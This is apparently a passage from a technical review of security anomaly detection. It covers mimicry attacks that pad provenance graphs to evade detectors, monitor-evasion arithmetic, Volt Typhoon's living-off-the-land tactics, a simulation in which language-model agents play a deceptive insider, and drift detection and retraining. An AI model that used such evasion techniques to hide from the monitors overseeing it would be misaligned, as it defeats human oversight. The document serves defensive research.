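Wagner and Soto's experiment was small, covering one exploit, one server program and one detector. They checked their sequence with a stricter detector related to pH but never ran the attack against a protected machine, and they did not measure how accurately an outsider could guess the baseline. They advised designers to monitor the arguments of system calls and the errors they return, and to keep the baseline as small and precise as possible.

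### Hiding in a provenance graph

Later detectors added context with provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections affect one another. These graphs are built much like the one in the Airbus design. Everything an intruder does can be traced to the program he broke into, so harmless actions added as padding might look suspicious too.

In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues tested attacks disguised as normal behaviour against five detectors: StreamSpot, Unicorn, ProvDetector, Pagoda and a whole-graph autoencoder they built. Their attacker could add activity but not remove or change any step of the original attack. They used more than 100 attack samples, and the disguised attacks evaded detection every time.

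This happens because these detectors cut a graph into small neighbourhoods or short paths and combine them into a fixed-length list of numbers. Unicorn, for example, covers at most three steps from each node. Harmless activity that starts more than three steps from the break-in therefore looks the same as it would in legitimate use.

The autoencoder shows the effect most simply because it describes a graph by the average of its nodes. Suppose the attack has m nodes whose average lies at a distance D from the average of a normal graph. If the attacker adds k nodes that lie exactly at the normal average, the distance falls to

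D·m/(m + k).

This reaches the threshold r when k = m(D/r − 1). An attack that starts at five times the threshold therefore needs four harmless nodes for each malicious node.

In some cases, attackers had to add many events to hide. In recordings of simple web browsing, the attacker had to add about 300,000 events, slightly more than a whole normal recording contained, before StreamSpot missed all the attacks. Copying the proportions of normal activity reduced this to about 40,000. In data from a more realistic exercise run by the US defence research agency DARPA, 80,000 added events were enough to escape both StreamSpot and Unicorn. That was less than 2% of the recorded activity, so the attacker needed to add proportionally less on the busier machine.

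ProvDetector was much easier to fool. It examines only the 20 rarest paths in a graph and raises an alert if at least three of them look abnormal. Goyal and colleagues found a harmless path that was rarer than any path in the attack. Adding 18 copies of it left room for at most two attack paths, too few to raise an alert. This took about 9,000 events, and they expected that number to stay the same even for months of activity, because the detector would still examine only 20 paths. A full alert queue can similarly hide an attack.

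Keeping the detectors' settings secret gave little protection. Goyal and colleagues changed one important setting in each of three detectors and reused the old disguises. Every attack still escaped in 14 of the 15 configurations, although a few of these had detected little to begin with. In a live test, an attacker who could not read the victim's logs visited popular websites instead of the ones the victim used. He fully escaped StreamSpot and Unicorn. ProvDetector raised no alert either, but some of his harmless visits appeared among its 20 rarest paths. Using the three detectors together did not stop an attacker who combined the disguises.

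The 100% success rate is strong evidence of a design flaw, but it does not estimate how often attackers would succeed in a company, because the browsing data contained one attack scenario recorded 100 times and the DARPA test used a single intrusion.

### What later detectors changed

Goyal and colleagues suggested judging smaller parts of the graph. Harmless activity can dilute an average over a whole machine but has less influence on the score of the process that does the damage.

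Three members of the team, Goyal, Wang and Bates, then built such a detector. *R-CAID* (2024) scores each process and links it directly to its root causes, however many steps away these are. An intruder who imitates other programs after breaking in still cannot change how he got in. In one DARPA attack, a remote-login service could be traced back to a web browser, a strange origin that a detector would miss if it examined only nearby nodes.

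R-CAID was tested against an attacker who knew its configuration, its training data and even its test data. On one dataset, the probability that it ranked a malicious process above a harmless one fell only from 0.99 to 0.94. Catching every malicious process in that dataset meant flagging 10% of the harmless ones, which is more than any SOC could handle. In the worst result, on another dataset, the detector still found 52% of the attacker's processes with no false positives. This result is more useful in practice, because an analyst who has one of these processes can follow the graph to the others.

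Other designs make padding less useful. *OCR-APT* (2025) relies on structure and behaviour rather than names and file paths, which an attacker can change without altering the attack. *ProvAgent* (2026) learns how much each identity's behaviour normally varies, so harmless activity that doesn't suit the program performing it increases suspicion. The detector in *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) starts from cautious rules and uses normal data only to reduce false alarms, so extra normal activity cannot outweigh a suspicious event. It also evaluates each event immediately, so padding after the attack is useless.

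In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine separate scores for a node's attributes, its surroundings and its interactions. When they repeated the 2023 attack, their detector still found every malicious node it had found before. False positives rose slightly, probably because the added events looked odd where the attacker had put them.

Such results are encouraging, but the 2023 attack was an easy test for these newer detectors. It was designed to distort a summary of a large graph, and the newer detectors no longer depend on such a summary. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the next step is to design attacks for detectors like theirs. R-CAID's result is stronger evidence because the attacker in its test adapted to the detector.

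Good results on standard datasets are a weak guide to practical value. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025) reimplemented eight leading provenance detectors and judged them unfit for practical deployment, despite reports of nearly perfect detection. Attackers can evade fixed rules too. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, cites an analysis in which small changes to a command evaded many public detection rules.

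### A simulated insider who tries to be unremarkable

An insider may have to deceive colleagues as well as software. *HBEE* (Ferrel, May 2026) simulated a company with 100 employees. A language model played each one, writing chat messages and sometimes naming a colleague as suspicious. In most runs, one employee was an insider with the goal of stealing data. A careless insider received only this goal, while an adaptive one was also told to be cautious, restrained and unremarkable. Employees could see one another's suspicions in only some runs. Ferrel preregistered his predictions and statistical tests before the first run. Of the 100 runs, 95 were valid.

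He predicted that colleagues would suspect the adaptive insider more than a randomly chosen innocent employee, but they suspected the insider less. No colleagues suspected the median insider, while two suspected the median innocent. Cliff's delta was −0.694, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.855 to −0.519. This is the share of all possible insider-innocent pairs in which the insider was more suspected, minus the share in which the innocent was. A value of −1 would mean that the innocent was always more suspected.

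Ferrel attributes the result to the adaptive insider's caution, but his comparison cannot establish this because it pools 20 careless insiders with 20 adaptive ones, so it does not isolate the effect of the instruction to be unremarkable. All 40 come from runs in which employees could not see one another's suspicions, so the result also provides little evidence about his further claim that sharing suspicions backfires. The innocent employees come from separate runs with no insider.

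The simulation also ranked all employees by a behavioural score. The careless insider's median rank was 51 out of 100, about what chance would produce. The adaptive insider's rank did not measurably differ, but this is not evidence that the score resists deception, because it did not distinguish even the careless insider from other employees.

The data do not show that the two ranks were equivalent either. Ferrel had set a limit of ±5 ranks. When employees did not share suspicions, the average difference over all pairs of runs was −1.2 ranks, with a confidence interval from −15.9 to +10.5. He counted this as support because the average fell within the limit, but the interval includes shifts two or three times as large.

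The simulation also recorded no file access or data transfer, so the insider could pursue theft without leaving the evidence most likely to expose him. It did record chat channels, message lengths, stated intentions, stress and progress at work.

A planned comparison with real email data also failed. Ferrel measured how unevenly communication was spread using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when a few people have nearly everything. The simulation scored 0.213 and email from the energy company Enron scored 0.730, but he had allowed a difference of only 0.10. The two figures measure slightly different things, since one counts messages shared by pairs of employees and the other counts each person's contacts, but the gap is large. Ferrel limited his conclusions to the simulation, as he had promised to do if this check failed.

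### Intruders who use legitimate accounts and tools

Imitation is also common outside laboratories. Dey and colleagues note that advanced intruders already use it when they build complex attacks. A February 2024 advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies gives the detailed example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations.

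The group had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. It signed in with valid accounts and relied heavily on administrative tools already installed on the machines, a practice known as living off the land. According to the agencies, it may in some cases have avoided using stolen accounts outside normal working hours so that it would not trigger alerts about unusual account activity.

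Even so, the group could not make everything look ordinary. To gain control of a whole network, it copied the database that holds the password hashes of the organisation's accounts. Administrators and backup software may have good reasons to access that database, but an invoice clerk does not. Defenders can therefore check whether such steps are normal for each type of account, even when the tool is legitimate.

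The agencies also reported that the group selectively deleted logs, which *SoK* distinguishes from imitation. An intruder who imitates normal behaviour leaves accurate records, while one who deletes or falsifies them removes the evidence the detector needs. Better baselines do not solve that problem, so log tampering needs a separate test.

Advisories describe only the intrusions that investigators eventually found, so they cannot be used to estimate how often detectors miss this kind of intrusion. They do show that an attacker may be willing to wait for years, far longer than most experiments last.

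### Designing a deception test

One of the Airbus team's three planned scenarios would test a detector against this kind of attacker. The team would train the detector on synthetic normal activity, then stop it from learning while an automated attacker tries to explore and exploit the network unnoticed. If the detector kept learning, a tester could not tell whether it missed an attack because the attack resembled normal activity or because the attack had changed the detector's baseline.

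The tester should first run the attack without any disguise. If the detector misses even this version, as the score in HBEE missed the careless insider, testing it on a disguised version can't show whether it resists deception.

The safest assumption for the main test is that the attacker knows the algorithm and has a good approximation of the baseline. Someone using Ines's account may be able to see her calendar and recently opened files, which reveal much of her routine. The attacker probably knows less about her colleagues' averages. Repeating the test with an attacker who knows only Ines's job and software shows how much protection the missing knowledge provides. If both attackers do equally well, the defender gains nothing by keeping the baseline secret.

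The tester should keep the attacker's goal the same while varying the methods, which can include the pace, working hours, order of steps, tools and surrounding harmless activity. The tester must also check that each version of the attack still achieves the goal on a working system.

The most promising variations involve information that the detector discards. The system-call monitors ignored arguments, and the provenance detectors of 2023 lost distant ancestry. Yang and colleagues' detector discards the order and timing of events between two nodes. They warn that it may underestimate slow theft mixed with legitimate access. For a detector that adds up risk, the obvious variation is to space the signals far enough apart that the risk from one fades before the next.

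The results should include the share of attacks found within the alert budget at the threshold the SOC uses. *Where the Numbers Come From* also points to detection time and to whether the threshold still works over a longer period. A deception test should add how many extra actions and days the attacker needed, and what he had gained by the first alert.

The thief who takes ten files a day from Ines's account has a 71% chance of causing an alert before he has all 400 files, but the median first alert comes on day 23, when he already has 230. Lowering the limit from 65 files to 60 raises the chance of an alert to 99% and brings the median forward to day 7, when he has 70. In a company with 1,000 accounts like hers, the same change raises false alerts from about one a day to six.

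## Detecting changes in normal behaviour and retraining the model

Every baseline goes out of date in practice, but deception tests keep the detector's model fixed, and the calculations for Ines's account assumed that her daily count would keep varying around 40. Someone has to notice when a baseline is out of date, decide which data to train the new model on, and check what was lost in retraining.

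### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Suppose Ines moves to a purchasing job on a Monday and opens 80 files a day from then on. This abrupt change is called sudden drift. Her old records are now misleading, so the ideal baseline would exclude them immediately.

If she keeps her old job but takes on another supplier every few weeks, her count might climb from 40 to 80 over a year. This is gradual drift. Last month's records are still a fair guide to this month's, so a baseline that adjusts slowly will raise few false alerts.

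At the end of each quarter, Ines opens 90 files a day for three days while she closes the accounts, then goes back to 40. This is recurring drift, and a detector needs a long history to recognise it. About 60 ordinary working days separate one closing from the next, so a baseline built on the last 30 days contains no data from the previous one. A detector using that baseline will raise an alert on all three days, every quarter.

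No single memory length suits all three cases. A detector that discards old data quickly adapts well to the new job but poorly to the end of the quarter.

### Changes in frequency and changes in meaning

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in how often familiar events happen, from concept drift, a change in what those events mean. If the company begins to require a scanned contract with every payment, Ines will open more files, but opening a file will still mean the same thing. If the company forbids clerks in June to copy suppliers' bank details to their laptops, an export that was routine in May becomes a violation, although the log records look identical.

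A behavioural baseline blurs this distinction because it treats whatever is common as normal. A change in how often a behaviour occurs is enough to make the baseline wrong, but if only the behaviour's meaning changes, its scores stay the same.

The organisation often knows about a change in meaning because it made the change itself. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, argues that a learning system should use this knowledge instead of waiting for errors. His system compares the old rule with the new one and re-examines only the stored records whose labels could have changed. If a payment limit falls from 5,000 to 3,000, for example, only payments between the two amounts need a new label.

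On a benchmark that included cybersecurity data, the system reprocessed 14.7% of the stored records, and the repaired model reached 92.3% accuracy. An update took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining from scratch. The method needs a written rule, so it can help with company policies and the labels based on them, but not with deciding what is normal for Ines, because nobody has a written rule for that.

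### How ADWIN detects a change

Most changes in people's work come without notice, so a detector also needs a statistical test to detect them. Comparing recent behaviour with past behaviour requires choosing how much of the past to keep. A long window gives accurate averages while work is stable, and a short one reacts faster when work changes. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, an algorithm that sets the window length from the data.

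ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each time a new value arrives, it takes these steps:

1. It adds the value to the window.
2. It divides the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁ values, and repeats this for different dividing points.
3. For each division, it calculates the difference between the averages of the two parts.
4. If a difference is larger than chance allows, it signals a change and drops the older part.

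The largest difference it allows is ε. In the version that Bifet and Gavaldà give in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*,

m = 2/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and ε = √[ln(4n/δ)/(2m)].

Here n is the length of the whole window, m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of its two parts, and δ is the risk of a false signal that the user accepts at each step. The allowance shrinks as both parts grow, because averages of more values vary less by chance.

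Suppose the window holds 60 days in which Ines opened 40 files a day, and she then moves to the job where she opens 80 a day. Dividing the counts by 100 gives averages of 0.40 and 0.80. With δ = 0.05, the test proceeds as follows.

| Days in the new job | Difference between averages | Allowed difference ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.68 | no change |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | no change |
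| 17 | 0.40 | 0.41 | no change |
| 18 | 0.40 | 0.40 (0.397) | change |

On the 18th day, ADWIN drops the 60 older days, and its estimate of her average jumps to 80.

That is slow for a count that doubled overnight. The formula allows for values anywhere between 0 and 1, while Ines's count normally varies by only about eight files. With the original 2007 definition of m, which is half the one used here, the test is even more conservative and would take 55 days to detect the same change. Anyone using a software library for this should check which definition it follows.

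This caution gives ADWIN two guarantees. If the true average has not changed, the probability of a false signal at any one step is at most δ. If the true averages of the two parts of its window differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN detects the change with a probability of at least 1 − δ. ADWIN also compresses its window so that memory use grows only with the logarithm of the window's length, and running one copy for each account therefore needs little memory.

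The guarantees assume that the values are independent, but values from successive working days are not, since a large batch of invoices can keep Ines busy all week. The risk δ also applies to each step separately, so with 1,000 accounts, a daily test and δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows up to 50 false signals a day. The real number should be much lower because the test is so conservative, but a company with many accounts still needs a δ much smaller than 0.05.

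ADWIN also compares only averages. If Ines starts to alternate between 20 and 60 files a day, her average stays at 40 and ADWIN does not react. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes an alternative, KSWIN, which compares whole distributions. For every possible value, KSWIN calculates the share of old values and the share of new values that are at or below that value. It signals drift if the largest gap between the two shares exceeds √(−ln α/n), where α sets the strictness of the test and n is the number of values in each window.

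With 30 days in each window and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.32. Half of Ines's new days have 20 files or fewer, compared with fewer than 1% of her old days. The gap is about 0.49, so KSWIN detects the change that ADWIN missed.

### Why a shift does not reveal its cause

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* applies both tests to a model's recent errors. A rise in errors is easy to interpret because it means the model is getting worse. But counting errors requires correct labels, and a SOC has these only for the few events that analysts have examined. The SOC can run the same tests on anomaly scores, which do not require labels, although the result is then less informative.

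If the average score in the finance department doubles in March, the clerks may have more work, a software update may be writing every log record twice, or someone may be copying files from several accounts. ADWIN gives the same output in all three cases if the scores are the same.

An automatic response can therefore do harm. When ADWIN cuts its window, it discards the record of how Ines worked before the change. This is right if she has a new job, but if a thief caused the rise, the detector loses the evidence against him and treats his activity as normal.

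A steady average does not prove that an account is safe either. If Ines normally opens 40 files a day, and a thief opens 40 a day from her account during her two weeks of leave, the average does not change.

A drift signal is a reason to look for a cause before retraining. Personnel records can confirm a transfer, and release notes can explain a jump in the number of log records. Testing each feature separately narrows the search. If only the file count has risen, and the folders, hours and machines are the same, extra work is a plausible explanation. New folders could mean a new job or an intruder, so someone has to ask Ines or her manager.

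### Four ways to retrain

Once the builders decide that a change is legitimate, they can update the model in several ways, which differ mainly in what old information the model loses.

| Method | What it forgets | Cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on a sliding window | Everything older than the window | A complete training run each time, and storage for the window | Old patterns raise alerts when they return, and scores may jump after each retraining |
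| Incremental updates | Whatever the new data happen to overwrite | Small updates and little storage | Performance on old patterns declines without any visible fault on new data |
| Replay memory | Patterns missing from the memory | Storage, longer updates and the work of choosing examples | Outdated examples keep old behaviour acceptable, and a hostile example does the same for an attack |
| Less weight for old data | Old patterns, at a steady rate | For an average, almost nothing | Alerts persist after a sudden change, and rare patterns fade |

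When Ines moves to 80 files a day, a detector that averages the last 30 days raises an alert on each of the first 12 days. After that, the average includes enough of the new days to bring her score below 25.

The usual way to give old data less weight is to update the average each day by

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × today's count.

This α sets the speed of forgetting and is unrelated to the α in KSWIN. With α = 1/30, the alerts continue for 14 days. The end of the quarter still has a slight influence, since a day 60 working days old has 13% of the weight of a new one. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises this kind of forgetting in Unicorn, one of the provenance detectors that Goyal and colleagues evaded, because important information fades along with the rest.

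These figures assume that the baseline learns from every day, including days that caused alerts. If it learns only from days it has accepted as normal, it excludes every day of 80 files, so the average stays at 40 and the alerts never stop. Such a detector adapts to the slow rise that a patient thief would cause, but it cannot adapt to an honest employee's new job unless someone labels the new behaviour as legitimate.

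Full retraining avoids this accumulation of small updates, but it relies on the assumption that the near future will resemble the recent past. Michel and colleagues tested that assumption on UGR16, a dataset with background traffic from a real internet provider and labelled attacks, recorded in July and August 2016. They split each week in two and, for each half-week, trained a new classifier on the previous half-week. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

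The classifier using the basic features scored 0.93 on average when its training and test data came from the same half-week. When it was trained on the preceding half-week instead, its score fell to 0.05 where the traffic changed most sharply. Frequent retraining did not help because the latest available training data predated the change.

### Catastrophic forgetting and replay memory

Incremental updates are attractive because they adjust the existing model instead of building a new one. Their typical failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new erases what the model learned before. This happens because a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. Training on new data changes these weights to reduce the error on that data, and nothing in the procedure protects older patterns.

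In *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, Knapińska and Furdek (2026) tested a static model and a continually updated one on data from a laboratory optical network. They introduced six types of attack on the fibre, such as jamming, one after another, then repeated the sequence. The static model recognised the attack it had learned at the start when it returned, but missed the other types. The updated model learned each attack in turn, but its accuracy dropped again when an earlier attack returned, regardless of how long it had been absent.

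Their remedy was a form of replay memory. The system collects measurements in batches of 100 and tests the model on each batch before training on it. If accuracy falls below 90%, it replaces benign measurements with stored attack measurements until these make up half the batch. After each change of attack, the model returned to its average accuracy 13.5 batches sooner than it did without the memory.

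The threshold for using the memory somewhat affected recovery time. The model took 5.5 batches longer to recover with a threshold of 85% than with 90%. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% shortened recovery by less than half a batch and made the model use the memory more often.

The test is clear evidence that stored examples speed up recovery, but it relied on operators labelling every batch, including the attacks the model had missed. Few SOCs could do this. The classifier also learned from examples of attacks, whereas a behavioural baseline learns mainly from normal activity. When a baseline loses an older pattern, the usual result is a false alert about legitimate activity, such as end-of-quarter work.

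A replay memory for Ines's account would keep a few of her quarter-end days and mix them into each update. This requires a model that can represent more than one kind of normal day, which a single average cannot do. Adding three days of 90 files each to 30 days of 40 raises the average to 44.5, which still leaves a quarter-end day far above the limit and lets a thief take 4.5 more files every day. An autoencoder that also receives the date could learn both patterns, or the detector could use a separate baseline for those three days.

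### METANOIA's four difficulties

Ying and colleagues faced four difficulties when they tried to build continual learning into a detector that works on provenance graphs. Their system, METANOIA, processes events in 15-minute windows and updates its model as it goes.

The model forgot what it had learned, as in the optical network. The obvious remedy is replay, but choosing which events to replay created a second problem, called the discrimination paradox. The system needs to keep malicious events out of its memory, but if it could already identify them, it would not need to learn how to detect them. It may therefore store an attack and learn to treat it as normal.

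The third difficulty was the number of false alerts caused by new software and rare tasks, which are unusual but not hostile. The fourth was that an analyst can do little with an alert about one event in a graph of millions, so the system also has to reconstruct the attack around it.

METANOIA addresses the paradox by keeping two scores. One measures how unusual an event is, using the model's error in predicting the event's type. The other, suspicion, reflects whether a program could have come under outside influence. Every network connection starts with a suspicion of 1, and every program and file with 0. Suspicion spreads when a program reads from a connection, writes a file or starts another program, and it falls by 5% at each step.

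METANOIA stores programs that are unusual but have a suspicion below 0.5 in the memory. When a new event has a path in the graph to one of these programs, METANOIA adds a temporary link between them so that the model takes the old context into account. Programs that are both unusual and suspicious go to a further filter, which looks for long, irregular chains of events spread over many different programs. The system then connects the remaining chains into a small graph for the analyst.

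This cautious way of filling the memory also keeps out harmless behaviour. Suspicion falls by 5% per step, so it takes 14 steps to drop below 0.5. A web browser is therefore nearly always suspicious, and METANOIA cannot store its normal behaviour, however harmless. Ying and colleagues name such long-running programs as a typical source of false alerts, which is one reason for the extra filter.

They tested the system on six recordings from two DARPA exercises held in 2018 and 2019, in which hired teams attacked computers that were also doing ordinary work. Each recording lasts 6 to 10 days, and the results below are averages over all six. Recall is measured over 15-minute windows instead of whole attacks, and precision is the share of flagged windows that contained part of an attack.

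| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental learning alone | 0.018 | 1.00 |
| METANOIA without links to remembered programs | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| METANOIA without the filter for chains of events | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| METANOIA without suspicion scores | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| METANOIA | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| KAIROS, an earlier provenance detector | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Incremental learning alone found every attack window but also flagged 340 harmless ones per recording, so fewer than two in a hundred alerts were real. That appears to be too many false alarms for the detector to be useful to analysts in this setting. Together, the additions in the full system reduced the number to 6.7 per recording.

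The experiment is less informative about drift itself. It did not test the full system with updates switched off, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from continual learning and how much from the filters. A ten-day recording also contains few of the changes that a company sees in a year. Ying and colleagues chose the system's settings using a day from one of the recordings, including an attack that also counts in the results.

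The remaining false alerts are a burden. Each recording averages 691 windows, or about a week, so 6.7 false alerts per recording is almost one a day. Eleven such environments would use up a budget of ten false alerts a day. METANOIA also raises extra alerts just after a real change in how people work, until its model adapts.

The memory stayed clean in five of the six recordings. In the sixth, from an Android system, the logs did not show which program had started which, so suspicion could not spread. As a result, 12 programs and other items from the attack entered the memory, and recall fell to 0.67. The protection depends on complete logs and covers only the memory. As described, the model trains on the current window's events, with no mention of removing the suspicious ones first.

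Speed may limit the method on busy machines. Processing a window took a little over two minutes on average, and the update took nearly half of that time. The busiest window, with 1.5 million events, took more than 12 of the available 15 minutes.

The comparison with KAIROS also shows how much can depend on the choice of training days. KAIROS uses a reference period to determine which names are rare. On one recording, it produced one false alert with 3 to 5 April 2018 as the reference period, but 95 when Ying and colleagues moved the period one day earlier.

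### Choosing features that drift less

The alternative to repairing a model after every change is to give it measurements that change less. Michel and colleagues score each feature for stability before they train anything. They sort its values into bins according to their distance from the median and calculate how far the shares of values in the bins have shifted between two periods:

distance = |p₁′ − p₁| + |p₂′ − p₂| + …,

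where p₁ is the share of values in the first bin in the earlier period and p₁′ its share in the later one. If 10% of Ines's days move from one bin to another between January and February, the distance is 0.2.

They measure this distance both from one period to the next and from the very first period. The second comparison is there to catch slow drift. If another 10% of her days move in the same direction every month, each monthly step is only 0.2, but after six months the distance from the start is 1.2. With all quantities scaled to between 0 and 1, the stability score is

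min[1 − (s + d)/2, 1 − e],

where s is the average change in the standard deviation, d the average step and e the average distance from the start. Taking the minimum means that a feature cannot earn a high score by being stable in only one way.

A feature that never changes would get a perfect score and detect nothing, so they also required the classifier to make substantial use of each feature they kept. Some of these features were ordinary, such as connection duration. Others came from a graph in which each combination of address and port is a node and each connection is a link. These features describe how groups of closely connected nodes grow and change. A port scan must contact many ports, so an attacker cannot remove its pattern from the graph without giving up the scan.

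Two classifiers, one using basic features and the other using stable features, were trained on the first two days of the UGR16 dataset and never updated. When the traffic changed sharply, the correlation fell to 0.03 for the classifier with basic features but was still 0.32 for the one with stable features. Averaged over the whole test, the classifier with stable features retained 60% of its initial performance, compared with 38% for the one with basic features.

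This is a useful gain without retraining, but it only postpones the problem. Later in the test, even the classifier with stable features fell to 0.07. The stability scores also appear to come from the entire dataset, including the test weeks, which a builder choosing features in advance would not have. Michel and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature's meaning can change while its distribution stays the same.

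They found that training on more history can hurt performance. When they trained on the whole first week instead of only the first two days, the classifier that used all the graph features did worse by 0.22 on average.

### When to retrain

Delaying retraining increases the number of false alerts. If a reorganisation moves 200 people from 40 files a day to 80, an outdated baseline produces 200 false alerts a day, which adds up to 4,000 for the SOC if retraining takes place 20 working days late.

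*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) reports the same effect in a simulation of 4,000 users, five of them malicious. Its detector combines signals from six kinds of log into a running estimate of whether each user is malicious. Even without drift, the detector flagged about 1.5% of the innocent users, or roughly 60 people, at its most sensitive setting.

The experimenters then shifted everyone's normal scores by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, starting on day 5, 10 or 15, to imitate a merger or a move to new software. The time needed to detect malicious users stayed within limits. A larger share of innocent users was flagged when the shift began earlier, because the old model of normal behaviour was wrong for more days. Because the shift was artificial and there were only two repetitions, the test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than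 for its size.

The paper points out that companies usually schedule such events, and suggests refitting the model of normal behaviour on data from after the change. The same idea works for individual transfers and the end of the quarter. Personnel and finance departments know these dates in advance, while ADWIN needed 18 days to detect that Ines had a new job.

Retraining should therefore have several triggers. After a planned change, the model should be retrained as soon as enough new data exist, while regular retraining handles gradual drift. If ADWIN or KSWIN signals an unexpected change, analysts should look for the cause before retraining. Whatever the trigger, it is safer to run the new model beside the old one for a while and compare them on recent activity, stored quarter-end days and recorded attacks, because the new model can miss attacks that the old one detected.

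How often to do regular retraining is harder to say, because none of these experiments followed real employees as their work changed. METANOIA's recordings came from staged exercises, the insider test used simulated people, and the optical data came from a laboratory. UGR16 contains real traffic, but it records connections between addresses rather than the daily work of a clerk or an administrator.

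A company can use its own logs to make a first estimate of when to retrain. It can train a baseline on one month of logs, leave it unchanged, and count the alerts in each following week. Most of these will be false, since attacks are rare. The first week in which alerts exceed the alert budget is the latest sensible time to retrain.

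## Using analysts' time to label events

A statistical test can detect that Ines's file count has changed, but only someone who knows her work can judge whether the change is legitimate. That judgment is a label, and an analyst can supply only a few dozen in a shift. A detector's builders must therefore choose which few events to show the analyst and decide how the model should use the labels.

### Which events to show

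| Choice | What the labels teach the model | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | Which unusual behaviour is harmless, and what confirmed attacks look like | Attacks with low scores |
| Scores nearest the threshold | Where the limit should lie | Attacks far below the limit, and harmless events far above it |
| Random sample | What the whole stream looks like, including errors far from the threshold | Nearly all attacks, because they are so rare |

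Suppose the company has 1,000 accounts like Ines's, and an analyst reviews ten of them a day. The ten highest counts will usually be those above 58. Fewer than one account a day exceeds the limit of 65, so the ten counts nearest the limit belong to almost the same accounts. Choosing between the highest scores and those nearest the threshold only matters when many events score well above the threshold, as in a stream of noisy alerts.

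If a thief takes ten extra files a day from Ines's account, the account reaches the top ten on about 14% of days. He needs 40 working days to take 400 files, so the analyst will see the account five or six times, but may assume each time that Ines was having a busy day.

If the thief instead opens 40 files a day during Ines's two weeks of leave, his score is 0 and neither method will select the account. A random sample of ten accounts a day has only about a 10% chance of including it at least once, but an analyst who looked at it would see that it was active while its owner was away. Random samples of single events are much less useful. If ten of a million events belong to attacks, 200 random labels have a 0.2% chance of including any of them.

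Correia, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *DQS*, compared these choices on simulated measurements from car powertrains. They added a fourth choice, which selects recordings whose anomaly scores follow different patterns, so that the labels cover more variety. They used the labels only to set the alert threshold. They requested labels in five rounds over 28 days, and in some runs deliberately made 30% of them wrong. The table gives the F1 score after the last round.

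| Choice | 1 label a round | 5 labels a round | 10 labels a round | 10 labels a round, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Highest scores | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Nearest the threshold | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Most varied | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The threshold chosen without labels scored 0.04, and the best possible threshold would have scored 0.68, so even a few labels helped a lot. Labels near the threshold were the least useful when all labels were correct, probably because the method started from a poor threshold and selected the wrong cases for labelling. Results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. The good result for ten random labels is unlikely to carry over to security logs, where such a small sample would rarely contain an attack.

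### The Airbus feedback layer

Dey and colleagues designed their feedback layer around the highest scores. The analyst sees only graphs with a high anomaly level.

Before showing an analyst a new graph, the system compares it with graphs that analysts have already marked as false positives. If it is similar enough, the system drops it without raising an alert. Otherwise the analyst receives the graph with the original log records and judges it. A real attack goes to the SOC as an alert. The events of a false positive go into the store used for this comparison, while dangerous but authorised behaviour goes into a separate store of permitted anomalies.

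The separate store is a sensible precaution. An administrator may have permission to copy the password database for a backup, but the same action from Ines's account would be an emergency. If the detector learned from the administrator that such copying is normal, it might score the copy from her account lower.

Another store holds past benign events and serves as a replay memory. It receives the false positives that the model should learn to accept and the randomly sampled low-scoring events, and the system can rebuild the model from it if necessary. No analyst checks the sampled events, so this part of the training data relies on the detector's own scores.

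Comparing new alerts with old false positives saves time, but it can also hide real attacks. Suppose an analyst marks Ines's 90 files on the day of the audit as a false positive. If the system matches graphs loosely, it may filter out a thief's day of 90 files before anyone sees it. A safer filter would also compare the folders, machine and time, and would expire when the auditors leave. Dey and colleagues do not define how similar two graphs must be to match.

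Dey and colleagues hoped to eventually automate some of the labelling. That would save more time, but still nobody would be checking the low-scoring events, where any missed attack would be.

### From AI2 to daily retraining at Google

In *AI 2* (2016), Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues at MIT and the start-up PatternEx had tried a similar approach on three months of logs from a large online platform. They described each user's day with 24 numbers and combined three outlier detectors into one score. Analysts labelled the highest-scoring cases, and the labels trained a supervised classifier, a model that learns from examples marked as attacks or normal activity. The system then used the detectors and the classifier together, and repeated the cycle as new labels arrived.

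By the twelfth week, the system found 86.8% of attacks while showing analysts 200 events a day. The outlier detectors alone found 7.9% with 200 events a day and 73.7% with 1,000. At 10 minutes per event, reviewing 200 events a day would occupy about four analysts full-time.

The evaluation also appears to have covered only part of the platform's traffic. Analysts saw 200 events a day and the false-positive rate was 4.4%, so the test included at most about 4,500 benign cases a day. The platform had hundreds of thousands of daily users, and 200 events would have covered a much smaller share of them. Veeramachaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their data counted unreported attacks as legitimate activity.

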